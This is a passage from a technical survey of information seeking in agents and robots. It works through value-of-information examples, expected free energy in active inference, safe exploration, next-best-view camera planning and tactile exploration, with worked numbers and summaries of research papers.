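The lift gives more information than the nudge but is worth less. Half the time the lift gives a "light" reading, which raises the robot's belief that the box is light to 0.9 and its expected payoff from 6 to 8, for an average gain of 1 point. The nudge makes the box slide only 30% of the time, but the robot is then certain and gains 4 points, for an average of 1.2. Much of the lift's information comes from "heavy" readings, which only confirm that the robot should use both arms. The second look can't raise the belief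 above 0.6, so its information about the weight never changes the decision.

The values also depend on the stakes. If the penalty for dropping the box were 40 points instead of 10, the robot would need a belief above 0.92 before using one arm. A single lift would then be worth nothing, although it would still yield 0.531 bits. The nudge would still be worth 1.2 points.

### When to stop sensing

Observations take time and energy, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is to observe again only while the expected benefit outweighs the time and energy required. Suppose each lift subtracts half a point, a dropped box again subtracts 10, and the sensor's errors are independent.

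| Readings so far | Belief in "light" | Information from another lift (bits) | Value of another lift (points) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.531 | 1.00 | Lifts |
| One "light" | 0.9 | 0.211 | 1.08 | Lifts again |
| Two "light" | 0.988 | 0.030 | 0 | Stops and uses one arm |
| One "heavy" | 0.1 | 0.211 | 0 | Stops and uses both arms |

The second lift yields less than half as many bits as the first but is worth slightly more, because the robot is now about to risk using one arm and a "heavy" reading would stop it. A third lift would be worthless because even a "heavy" reading would only bring the belief back to 0.9, and the robot would still use one arm. Psychologists can use the same calculation as a standard for judging when people stop looking.

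Because this rule considers only the next lift, it can make the robot stop too early. With a 40-point loss for a dropped box, the first lift is worth nothing by itself, so the robot never starts. But if it lifted once, and lifted again only after a "light" reading, it would on average gain 1.39 points and lose 0.75 to lifting. The rule never makes the robot stop too late if the robot's model is right. When one more lift is worth more points than it uses up, lifting must be better than stopping, because the robot can always stop afterwards.

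### Planning over beliefs

An agent can avoid stopping too early by planning whole sequences of actions and observations. The Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning, usually gives the value of acting in a particular state of the world. Yang and colleagues apply it to the agent's beliefs instead. Written out for a belief $b$, it is

$$Q(a,b)=\sum_x b(x)R(a,x)+\sum_o P(o\mid a,b)\,\max_{a'}Q(a',b_{a,o}),$$

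where $R$ is the reward and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The first term is the reward the agent expects now. The second is the reward it expects later, when it will know more. Carrying the box ends the task, so its second term is zero. A lift has an immediate reward of −0.5, but it leads to beliefs from which the robot can choose better. With the original payoffs, a robot that solves this equation expects 6.87 points, compared with 6 if it never lifts.

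The robot therefore lifts the box without any reward for curiosity. Some researchers conclude that information seeking needs no separate drive, since an agent that maximizes long-run reward over its beliefs already explores exactly as much as it should. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has better food, but crawling there uses energy and delays the next meal. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to the future, it should check the bush. If it cares mainly about the next few meals, it should stay, so an agent can explore optimally and still never learn which action was best.

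In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether exploration can emerge from training on reward alone. They trained a language model to choose among three slot-machine arms whose payout rates stayed fixed for a random number of rounds. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always picking the best arm scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the rates lasted 30 rounds on average. Thompson sampling, a standard strategy with exploration built in, scored 0.61. With a very short memory, the model scored −0.05. When the rates changed every round, it scored 0.04, but this does not show that it had stopped exploring, because the strategies with built-in exploration also scored about zero. A larger reservation is that the training data came from random actions, so the model didn't have to find the rewarding experiences itself.

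Agents that must collect their own data can fail badly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested six types of network on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and remember it. Success earns 1 point. When each wrong step lost the agent 1/128 of a point, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero, although the penalty did not change the best strategy. Adding a bonus for novelty, of which the paper tested two kinds, raised the rate to as much as 59% for networks with memory, but to no more than 1% for the one without. But when the agent already earned a reward for each step of progress along the path, one of the bonuses lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory, in one case from 75%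 to 61%.

The Bellman equation defines how much exploration is worthwhile, but these networks did not solve it. They learned from the rewards they received, and an agent that has never reached the end of the path has had no chance to learn what reaching it is worth. The equation can be solved directly for the box because the robot's belief depends only on how many more "light" readings than "heavy" ones it has had. In larger problems, the number of possible beliefs grows too quickly for this. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the usual division between exploring and collecting reward as an approximation, used because nobody can calculate the second term.

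Lidayan and colleagues similarly regard intrinsic rewards as corrections for an agent's poor estimates of value. They also describe a form of bonus that does not change which way of learning and acting is best:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $\phi$ scores everything the agent has experienced so far, for example by counting the places it has visited, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over an endless run, these bonuses add up to $-\phi(h_0)$ whatever the agent does, provided $\phi$ stays bounded. They can encourage an agent to explore early on, but they can't make endless exploration pay.

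A second reply to the argument is that an agent often doesn't know what its future tasks will be. Yang and colleagues suggest that curiosity may serve to improve an internal model for whatever task comes along. In principle, the equation can cover this too by treating the future task as another unknown. If there is a 5% chance that the robot will later have to return the box to its depot for 20 points, it gains 0.875 points on average by knowing the depot rather than guessing among the eight. But if the robot can scan the label when that task arrives, scanning it now is worth nothing. Uncertainty about future tasks is a reason to gather some information early, especially information that will be hard to get later, but not a reason to count every bit equally.

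### Information about chosen unknowns

Yang and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent still maximizes expected information gain, but only about the unknowns that affect its reward. In the box example, that means the weight and not the depot. The agent is then no longer drawn to the label, and it doesn't have to plan over all future beliefs. But this method does not rank the nudge above the lift, because both give information about the weight, and information gain doesn't measure how bad each kind of mistake would be.

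Choosing which physical parameters to treat as unknown is hard when a robot has a hundred of them. Quasi-Optimal Experimental Design, a method by Yu and colleagues, makes this choice as the robot explores. It uses the parameters' Fisher information matrix, whose off-diagonal entries measure how much the effects of two parameters overlap.

The method first searches for parameter values that make simulated movements match the recorded ones. It then finds the combinations of parameters that can be estimated from the movements, dropping any whose Fisher information is below 0.1 or below 1% of the highest. A combination may mix several parameters. For example, a push can show how strongly a box resists, but not how much of that resistance comes from mass and how much from friction. The method therefore selects individual parameters that together cover the remaining combinations, and rejects any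 parameter that nearly duplicates one already chosen.

The method also corrects for the parameters it leaves out, called nuisance parameters. If $k$ stands for the selected parameters and $n$ for the nuisance ones, the method scores an action by the trace of

$$F_{kk}-F_{kn}F_{nn}^{-1}F_{nk}.$$

The subtracted term is the apparent information about the selected parameters that the nuisance parameters could equally explain. Suppose a robot wants to know a box's mass, and a push gives information of 100 about mass and 100 about friction, with an overlap of 90. The adjusted score for mass is $100-90^2/100=19$. If hefting the box gives information of 60 about mass with no overlap, its score stays at 60. Hefting is more informative about mass, but a robot that ignored friction would choose the push because it would compare 100 with 60.

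Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated four-legged, humanoid and wheeled robots and a robotic hand, with 31 to 119 physical parameters each. After exploration, the method's error in predicting the robots' movements was 35.23% lower than that of a version that scored all the parameters, and 21.98% lower than that of a version that selected parameters but ignored the rest. The errors in the parameter estimates were often similar across the versions, so the improvement came mainly from estimating the influential parameters more accurately. For the humanoid, 16 of the 119 parameters accounted for 53% of the prediction error.

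The differences were larger on a real robot arm, which had to work out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick the one with the most friction, and balance a stack. It succeeded 89% of the time with the full method, 17% when it ignored the nuisance parameters, and 8% when it scored all the parameters. (Yu and colleagues describe 18 trials per method, which cannot give exactly 8%, so the number of trials behind that figure is unclear.)

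Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method collects at least a fixed fraction of the most information that any strategy could collect about all the parameters together. This guarantee is little evidence of usefulness, since the version designed to maximize that total directly did worse in the experiments. The method chooses actions for what the robot can learn from them, which may not be what its task requires. It also stops exploring when the variance of its estimates and its prediction error fall below preset thresholds, regardless of how valuable further improvement would be. When training a robot for a task, Yu and colleagues add the information score to the task reward. Theories based on expected free energy also combine information with preferences in one score.

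### When probing can do damage

Looking at a box leaves it unchanged, but lifting it may spill or break the contents. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, list irreversibility among five constraints that make errors harder to undo for a physical agent than for one that operates a computer. If the robot knows the risk, it can add the expected damage to the cost of sensing. A 5% chance of breaking something worth 30 points is an expected loss of 1.5 points, more than the 1.0 points the lift is worth. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 3 points, so even a perfect sensor would not justify the lift, because certainty about the weight is worth only 2 points.

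The robot may have to touch an object to find out how easily it breaks, so many methods of safe exploration limit the robot to actions that seem safe even on pessimistic assumptions. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider a robot reaching across a table of bottles that look alike but differ in weight and friction. The robot predicts how far each bottle would tip, adds a margin for its uncertainty, and moves only if the result is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 degrees and the robot predicts a tilt of 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. With a margin of two standard deviations, the pessimistic estimate is 11 degrees, so the robot doesn't make the move. If a gentler touch nearby reduces the standard deviation to 2, the estimate falls to 9 degrees and the robot can make the move. The information from the gentler touch is valuable because it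 lets the robot count more actions as safe. When several bottles can move, however, the method no longer guarantees the robot a safe way back.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) test each plan in many sampled models of how the world might work. The robot may use a plan only if its expected damage stays below a limit in every model. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the truth. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one was. Within the damage limit, the robot maximizes its task reward, and it explores only when the plan with the highest reward would not provide enough information. This removes the need to tune an exploration bonus.

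For one class of models, Vignola and colleagues prove that the robot stays within the damage limit throughout learning with high probability, and that it finds a nearly optimal way of acting in a finite number of attempts. The proof assumes that the robot starts with at least one way of acting that is safe in every world it considers possible. The limit applies to average damage, so a robot could stay within it and still occasionally break something valuable. The researchers report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots, with far fewer samples than the proof requires. They also built a version for larger problems that uses an ensemble of neural networks, but it could approve a dangerous plan if all the networks shared the same mistake.

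## Expected free energy as a single score for learning and for goals

A robot that has a task to finish and something to learn needs a way to weigh task reward against information. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London, does this by writing goals as probabilities. The agent's model of what it will sense gives a high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to have. For an animal, these might include a normal body temperature, and for the robot, a box that arrives with nothing spilled.

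In this theory, an agent perceives by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses, and it acts to make what it senses fit its model's predictions. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, describe both perception and action as inference. The agent infers the hidden state of the world and treats its choice of policy (a planned sequence of actions) as another unknown to infer.

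For perception, the agent minimizes variational free energy. If $q$ is its belief about a hidden state $x$ after an observation $o$, this is

$$F=D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log_2 p(o\mid x)\big].$$

The first term measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the second measures how poorly the new belief explains the observation. When the robot saw the card sag and raised its belief in "heavy" to 0.75, the terms were 0.19 and 1.13 bits. Their sum, 1.32 bits, is the surprise of an observation with a probability of 0.4. Any other belief would give a higher $F$; keeping the even split, for example, gives 1.53 bits. Minimizing free energy therefore leads to the same belief as Bayes' rule, or to the closest one the agent can represent.

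An agent can't calculate $F$ for an observation it has not yet made, so it ranks its policies by expected free energy. For a single action,

$$G(a)=-\,\mathrm{EIG}(a)-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\log_2\tilde p(o),$$

where EIG is the expected information gain and $\tilde p(o)$ is the preferred probability of an observation. $G$ is a cost, so lower is better. Both terms have a minus sign because the agent wants more of each. If we reverse the signs, $-G$ is the expected information gain plus the expected log-probability of preferred observations.

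Suppose the robot can lift the box or take a second look. Lifting spills something 5% of the time, whatever the weight, and looking never does. The robot's preferred probability is 0.99 for seeing no spill and 0.01 for seeing one. It has no preference between "heavy" and "light" readings, so they add the same amount to both scores and can be left out.

| Action | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected log-probability of preferred observations (bits) | $G$ (bits) |
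|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the box | 0.531 | −0.346 | −0.185 |
| Take a second look | 0.029 | −0.014 | −0.015 |

The lift has the lower score, so the robot lifts. If the preferred probability of a spill were one in ten thousand, the lift would score 0.134 and the look would score −0.029, so the robot would look.

Many active-inference agents choose each action with a probability proportional to $2^{-dG}$, where $d$ is called the precision or inverse temperature, so they don't always take the action with the lowest score. With the scores in the table, the robot would lift 53% of the time at a precision of 1 and 77% of the time at a precision of 10.

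### The dark room

Free energy is never lower than surprise, so an agent that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. Critics asked why such an agent would not find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

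Friston, the physicist, replies that a dark room minimizes the entropy of sensations, but surprise in the theory means how improbable those sensations are under a particular agent's model. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty receives little stimulation but is very surprised. Some animals live in caves because evolution has fitted them to expect darkness. If the robot's preferred probability of darkness is 0.01, each dark moment adds 6.6 bits to $G$, compared with almost nothing if the probability is 0.99.

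The information theorist Thornton objects that this makes the theory fit almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that all see a pink blob and minimise surprise, but calculate probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that selection would favour it. The philosopher Clark points out that many species live in the same wood, and doubts that the theory could be used to tell which of them is optimal.

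Friston's reply removes the contradiction, since darkness can be surprising under a model. But the explanation then depends mostly on the animal's preferences, so the theory needs independent evidence of what they are. Otherwise, a researcher can explain any behaviour by assuming preferences that match it.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) separates the question of why an agent leaves a dark room from the question of why it explores. Preferences can explain why it leaves, but it might just move to a familiar, well-lit room. The information term in $G$ gives it a reason to go somewhere it doesn't know.

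Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, note that Friston's reply does not apply to an agent without preferences. They reward such an agent for gaining information about how the world works and penalise it for random transitions. The agent explores while there is something to learn, then favours the most predictable transitions, so a dark room could attract it again once it had learned everything else.

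Having both terms in the score does not guarantee sensible behaviour either. Langer and colleagues simulated racetrack agents that preferred not to touch the walls. When the agents learned every part of their model at once, they generally ended up always turning left or always turning right, and their internal states carried no information about what they sensed. The researchers had to estimate one part of the model separately before the agents could learn the rest.

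### Does the information term follow from free energy?

The usual argument for $G$ is that an agent that always minimizes free energy must expect its policies to minimize it in the future too. Because it doesn't know its future observations, it has to use an expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, carried out this step literally. They took the formula for $F$, applied it to a future moment under a given policy, and averaged over the predicted observations. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is

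$$\mathrm{FEF}(a)=G(a)+\mathrm{EIG}(a).$$

Adding the information gain back cancels the term that made $G$ favour exploration. In the box example, the lift would then score 0.346 and the look 0.014, so the robot would look. With $G$, it lifted the box only because of that term, which does not come from extending $F$. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the term is in $G$ "by construction".

They also argue that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. In perception, $F$ penalizes the distance between the new belief and the prior, which keeps the agent from overreacting to one noisy observation. In planning, the same term would penalize any observation likely to change the agent's beliefs. However, this penalty depends on how the designer writes the preferences. If they apply only to observations and not to the belief update, as in the box example, the penalty cancels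 out and the agent is merely indifferent to information. The agent has no reason to seek information in either case, so the main criticism still holds.

Millidge and colleagues propose that an agent should instead minimize the KL divergence between the future it predicts and the future it prefers. This score contains the same information term and a further reward for noisy observations. For an agent with no preferences, these two terms add up to the entropy of the observation, so the robot would go back to watching the random lamp. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't count against using $G$ as a score, and that a proper derivation might exist in continuous time.

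Researchers have since answered the criticism in several ways. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep ordinary free energy and change the model. They add "epistemic priors", which make informative futures more probable in advance. One, for example, gives a higher probability to states in which the agent expects clear observations. Minimizing ordinary free energy on this model gives the average of $G$ plus a penalty for changing beliefs, so the agent can perceive and plan with the same objective. But the agent has to calculate the priors from its own current beliefs. The researchers also chose these priors because they produce the terms of $G$, so their proof shows that $G$ can be derived from free energy without showing that it must be.

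*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this approach to agents that are still learning their model. In the resulting score, information about how states produce observations counts twice, while information about how states change counts once. The paper argues that this is not double counting, because each of the two counts comes from a different prior. Even so, the relative weight of the two kinds of learning depends on which priors a designer adds.

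Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, replaces expected free energy with a single KL divergence, which the agent minimizes for both perception and action using standard methods. For action, this criterion differs by an entropy term from a form of expected free energy, but active-inference researchers had not used that form. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) defends $G$ by deriving it from a path-integral version of the free energy principle, a general theory of systems that maintain themselves, and by presenting it as a combination of Bayesian decision theory and Lindley's experimental design. The derivation will persuade only those who already accept the principle, but the connection to decision theory and experimental design is a reason to find $G$ useful however it is derived.

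### When every policy is equally informative

An agent whose score includes the information term can still show no curiosity. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved this for linear-Gaussian models, in which the belief is a bell curve, each action shifts the state by a fixed amount, and the sensor has constant Gaussian noise. Corva (July 2026) showed in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* that a small change to the sensor model restores curiosity.

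The Gaussian formula for information gain, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma_X^2/\sigma_o^2)$, depends on the spread of the belief and the size of the noise, but not on the agent's position. An action moves the centre of the belief without changing its spread, so every policy yields the same number of bits. The information term then has no effect on the ranking of policies, and the agent pursues only its preferences.

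Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates its position from the signal of a beacon at position 0. It can stay at the beacon or move to position 2, and either way its belief about its position will have a variance of 2 before the next reading.

| Sensor noise | Gain from staying at 0 (bits) | Gain from moving to 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of 1 everywhere | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

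In the second row, the robot learns over three times as much by staying. It should move only if the preference term favours position 2 by more than 0.55 bits.

Corva proves that for a sensor with a single reading, the information term varies between policies whenever the robot's actions let it reach places with different noise. He also simulated two agents in a maze where one of two arms held a reward. Both first went to the arm they thought more likely to hold the reward, which also contained a cue to the reward's location. The agent that assumed constant noise stayed there. The other agent's model accounted for the cue being clear at close range, so it read the cue, learned that it was in the wrong arm, and crossed to the other.

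The proof applies to an approximate agent that evaluates the noise at its predicted position. Corva leaves open whether it holds for exact beliefs, which would no longer be bell curves. Any score based on information gain would tie in the same way, so the loss of curiosity is not specific to expected free energy. Control theorists had described the condition about fifty years earlier, as the case in which a controller gains nothing by probing. Real cameras and microphones usually get worse with distance, so an engineer who models their noise as constant may remove the robot's only reason to move closer.

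### Staying near the food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares active inference with the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent has no preferences and does not seek information, but tries to keep its future as varied as possible. In the September 2026 experiments, this agent maximized the total entropy of its future choices, giving later choices less weight. Because death leaves only one possible action, and therefore no entropy, the agent avoids starving without any explicit instruction to survive.

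The agents lived on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with no energy died. The active-inference agent preferred being alive to being dead, but had no other preferences among positions or energy levels.

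At a high precision of 10, the active-inference agents spent 99.8% of their time at one source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 at a precision of 0.5. To compare the agents fairly, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also chose a precision of 0.8, at which the active-inference agent lived about as long as its rival and made about equally varied choices.

| | Active inference (precision 0.8) | Maximum occupancy |
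|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| Time spent on a food source | 41% | 26% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 22% | 42% |

Staying near one source makes sense for an agent that seeks both food and information. With the main settings, a source gains or loses its food with probability 0.2 at each step, so an agent standing on it learns about 0.72 bits per step. The other source is eight moves away, and the agent learns nothing on the way and only about 1 bit when it arrives. The version of the score in these experiments favors staying even more, because it rewards the agent for being where its sensor is accurate even if there is nothing left to learn.

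The comparison therefore doesn't show that active-inference agents explore poorly in general. These agents knew the map in advance and were uncertain only about the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that such agents would range more widely in a world with more hidden facts. The researchers also manually set the penalty for dying. The value that matched the agent's specified preferences was about 1,382, but it made the agents so cautious that the researchers used 100. Moreno-Bote helped originate the maximum occupancy principle, and counting trips favours an agent whose only aim is variety.

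### What the score adds to a weighted sum

An engineer could instead score each action by its expected reward plus $\beta$ times its expected information gain in bits, where $r(o)$ is the reward for observation $o$. When the robot is choosing a single action, this score ranks the options in the same order as $G$ if the preferred probabilities are proportional to $2^{r(o)/\beta}$. Both scores would make the robot scan the irrelevant depot label if the depot were among its unknowns.

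One answer is therefore that the framework adds nothing to the choice itself. The weight $\beta$ remains as part of how strongly the preferences favour some observations over others. Changing the preferred probability of a spill from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand made the robot look instead of lift, and lowering $\beta$ could have done the same. Researchers who use $G$ still adjust the balance by hand, as with the penalty for death on the grid.

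Supporters of active inference answer that its advantage is having one model for everything. The agent can use the same kind of inference to perceive, learn and plan, and its curiosity is part of the objective instead of an added bonus. The theory also goes beyond a weighted sum by claiming that an animal's preferences match the states in which such animals are usually found. If biologists could measure how often an animal is in each state, they could calculate its preferences, and the weight on information would no longer be adjustable. The theory would then predict how much food or safety the animal should give up to learn something, and an experiment could prove it wrong. An engineer who writes a robot's preferences by hand has no such measurement to fix the weight.

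## Robots that move to see and touch to find out

Many working robots rank their actions by something quicker to compute than the full expected information gain that should rise with it, such as the area of unseen surface a camera would reveal. Others learned where to look by copying people, so they use no score. The methods also depend on whether the robot is moving a camera, handling an object or collecting pictures to train its own vision.

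### Choosing the next view

In next-best-view selection, a robot building a model of an object or a room decides where to put its camera next. The unknown is the shape of whatever the camera hasn't seen yet, and the actions are moves to positions the camera can reach.

Suppose a robot has scanned a kettle from the front with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible point. The planner divides the space around the kettle into small cubes called voxels and labels each one occupied, free or unknown. It lists positions the camera could take and removes those the arm can't reach. For each remaining position, it traces lines of sight through the map and counts the unknown voxels they would cross before hitting something solid. If a view from the left would reveal 400 and a view from above 650, the robot moves the camera above the kettle. It takes a new scan, relabels the voxels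 and repeats until no position would reveal enough unknown voxels.

This count equals the expected information gain in bits only if each unknown voxel is equally likely to be full or empty, independently of its neighbours, and one look would reveal which. Real objects don't meet these conditions. For example, a voxel beside a visible patch of metal is probably metal too, so looking at it gives the robot little information. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways of weighting the voxels. According to the survey *Active Perception in Mobile Manipulation*, Delmerico and colleagues compared these methods and found that robots took quite different routes depending on which one they used, and that no method was best in every scene.

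The best view also depends on the task. A robot that has to pick up the kettle should look for the handle, even if a view of the base would add more surface to the model. The survey describes planners that choose views by the quality of the grasps those views would reveal. These planners did better at grasping than planners that tried to complete the model.

### Fisher information for learned scene models

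Newer systems often replace the voxels with a learned model of how the scene looks. In Gaussian splatting, a popular kind, the model is a large set of soft, coloured ellipsoids. *AGILE-GS* (2026) describes each ellipsoid by its position, orientation, size, opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. To draw the scene from a new position, the computer projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends them in order of depth. Training adjusts them until the drawings match the photographs.

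The unknowns are now the ellipsoids' parameters. FisherRF, a method by Jiang and colleagues, scores a candidate view by its Fisher information about those parameters, relative to the information in the photographs already taken. Jiang later extended the approach to robots that must also track their own position, and to choosing views for grasping objects in clutter.

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Optimization for Camera View Selection*, derive the gain in a simplified case where only the ellipsoids' colours are unknown. Let $w$ list how much each ellipsoid contributes to a new pixel, and let $G$ be the sum of $ww^{\top}$ over all earlier pixels. If the noise has a variance of 1, the new pixel's gain in bits is

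$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+w^{\top}G^{-1}w\right).$$

Suppose four earlier pixels showed only the kettle's lid and one showed only its spout. Another pixel of the lid would yield $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\tfrac14)$, or 0.16 bits, while another pixel of the spout would yield 0.5 bits.

A real scene has too many parameters for this calculation. With a million parameters, $G$ would have a trillion entries. *LiTe-GS* (2026) explains that FisherRF therefore keeps only the diagonal, which loses some accuracy, and that it still has to repeat the calculation for every candidate view.

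Chen and colleagues go further and remove most of the calculation. They show that, after several approximations, seeking Fisher information amounts to looking at surfaces that earlier cameras covered poorly. Their score for a candidate view is a weighted sum over the ellipsoids it would show, in which each one contributes

$$\frac{1+\max_c\, d_c\cdot d}{2}.$$

Here $d$ is the direction from which the new camera would see the ellipsoid, and the $d_c$ are the directions from which earlier cameras saw it. The contribution is 1 if an earlier camera looked from the same direction, 0.5 if the closest one was at a right angle, and 0 if the only earlier view was from the opposite side. The robot picks the view with the lowest total.

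In tests on 15 real scenes, this rule gave better reconstructions than FisherRF, even though it only approximates the quantity that FisherRF computes more exactly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in FisherRF's score, which depends on which ellipsoids hide which others. That changes rapidly while the model is still training. The coverage score depends mostly on the camera positions, which the robot knows.

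The approximation replaces the gain with a lower bound, which can rank views differently. Suppose one pixel would blend equal parts of a surface with 100 earlier observations and a surface with only one, while another pixel would show a surface with ten. The formula ranks the first pixel higher, since $w^{\top}G^{-1}w$ is 0.505 for it and 0.1 for the second, but the bound ranks the second higher because the heavily observed surface dominates the first pixel's score.

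*VCURF* (2026) cites another test, which followed FisherRF's own procedure, in which a coverage criterion beat methods based on uncertainty or approximate information gain. It also points out that a view with a large predicted error need not improve the model most. A shiny kettle, for instance, may keep producing errors from every side because its reflections are hard to model, much as the noisy television keeps producing them.

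*A Test-Time Solver for Uncertainty-Aware 4D Novel View Synthesis* (2026) uses a network that predicts its own uncertainty about a view in one pass, without retraining for each scene. Starting with four photographs of a room with a bonsai, the system used this uncertainty to choose further views from 255 candidates. After eight photographs, its predicted images of unseen views were far more accurate than when the views were chosen at random. But the most uncertain candidate usually showed a part of the room that no photograph had covered, so a rule that just picked uncovered areas might have chosen much the same views.

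### When the object is moving

All these planners assume the kettle will still be in the same place when the camera arrives. Li, Mantovani and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Motion-Uncertainty-Aware Next-Best-View Planning for Moving Object Reconstruction*. One motivation is whale research, where a robot might have only a short time to see the animal from several sides.

Their planner has two unknowns: the object's surface and where the object will be in a moment. It receives noisy position readings from a separate sensor and works as follows:

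1. It estimates the object's position and velocity from recent readings and predicts both one step ahead, with a measure of the uncertainty.
2. It places candidate viewpoints on an ellipse around the predicted position, stretched in the directions where that position is least certain.
3. It removes the viewpoints that the robot can't reach in one step.
4. It draws up to 40 possible future states of the object, scores every viewpoint for each of them, and averages the scores.
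5. The robot goes to the viewpoint with the highest average, scans the object, and starts again.

The score is the area of the image that would show the edge of the unknown region, minus the area that would show surface already scanned, with more distant parts counting less. It therefore measures coverage rather than information in bits. The averaging matters because a viewpoint can be excellent for one possible movement of the object and useless for another. If the object is equally likely to go straight or turn, a view that would score 100 in the first case and 10 in the second averages 55, so a view that would score 60 in both cases is better.

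In simulation, Li and colleagues measured what share of the surface the robot had seen after ten steps.

| How the robot chose among reachable viewpoints | Share of surface seen |
|---|---|
| At random | 64.8% |
| Best score at the single most likely future state | 67.1% |
| Best average score over 40 possible states | 70.8% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 6 to 10 points. Averaging slowed the planner only slightly, increasing scoring time from 427 to 479 milliseconds. A faster robot saw more of the surface because it could reach good viewpoints in time.

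A real wheeled robot saw more of the object with this planner than with two simpler ones at all three levels of sensor noise, with four trials at each level. One simpler planner chose views based on the object's current position, and the other only kept the robot close to the object's predicted position. With the second, the robot often stopped finding new surface, because it could follow the object without seeing all its sides. The researchers took the position readings from a motion-capture system and added noise to them. Finding the object with the robot's own camera would be harder.

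### What a push reveals

No camera position can show whether a closed carton is full. To find out, the robot has to act on the carton, which is called interactive perception. Bohg and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017. *Active Perception in Mobile Manipulation* defines it as using movement to change the scene and not just the viewpoint. The action creates a sensory signal that would not otherwise exist, and the robot can interpret the signal by relating it to the action. If a carton slides 2 cm after a hard push, it is probably heavy or on a rough floor, while the same slide after a gentle push suggests a lighter carton or a smoother floor.

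A push can separate touching objects, as in Bajcsy's example, but it can also reveal how strongly an object resists and which way a door swings. A squeeze can reveal stiffness. However, the action may alter what the robot is trying to measure. A robot feeling for the edges of a loose block in the dark will knock the block out of position, so its earlier touches no longer show where the block is.

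### Finding an object's shape and position by touch

*Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation* (Gordon, Baraki and colleagues, 2025), a study for the robotics conference ICRA 2026, describes a robot that has no camera and must work out an object's shape and position at the same time. Its two fingers face each other, and each has a soft tip that senses whether it is touching something and which way the touched surface faces. The object can be any rigid shape without hollows, and the robot is given only the position of the ground. In each action, both fingers move in straight lines towards the object's estimated centre for one second, so the robot chooses only the angles of approach.

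The robot first needs an estimate of the object's starting position and shape that fits all its touches. Simulating every poke from a guess, then adjusting the guess until the simulated touches match the real ones, works badly because contact is abrupt. If a simulated finger misses the object by a centimetre, moving the guess by a millimetre changes nothing, so the robot can't tell which way to adjust it. Once the guess has moved far enough for the finger to hit, the whole simulated path changes suddenly.

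Gordon and colleagues instead treat the object's entire path as unknown and allow it to break the laws of physics, at a penalty. The program adds up how badly a guess fits the touches and how much impossible physics it requires, such as forces between things that aren't touching, solid bodies that overlap, or an object that bounces up from the ground by itself. A guess that is 10 mm off now gets a larger penalty than one that is 9 mm off, so the program can improve its guess gradually.

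To choose the next action, the robot maximizes an approximation to expected information gain,

$$\mathrm{EIG}\propto\log\det\!\left(F_{\text{new}}\,I_{\text{old}}^{-1}+\mathbf 1\right),$$

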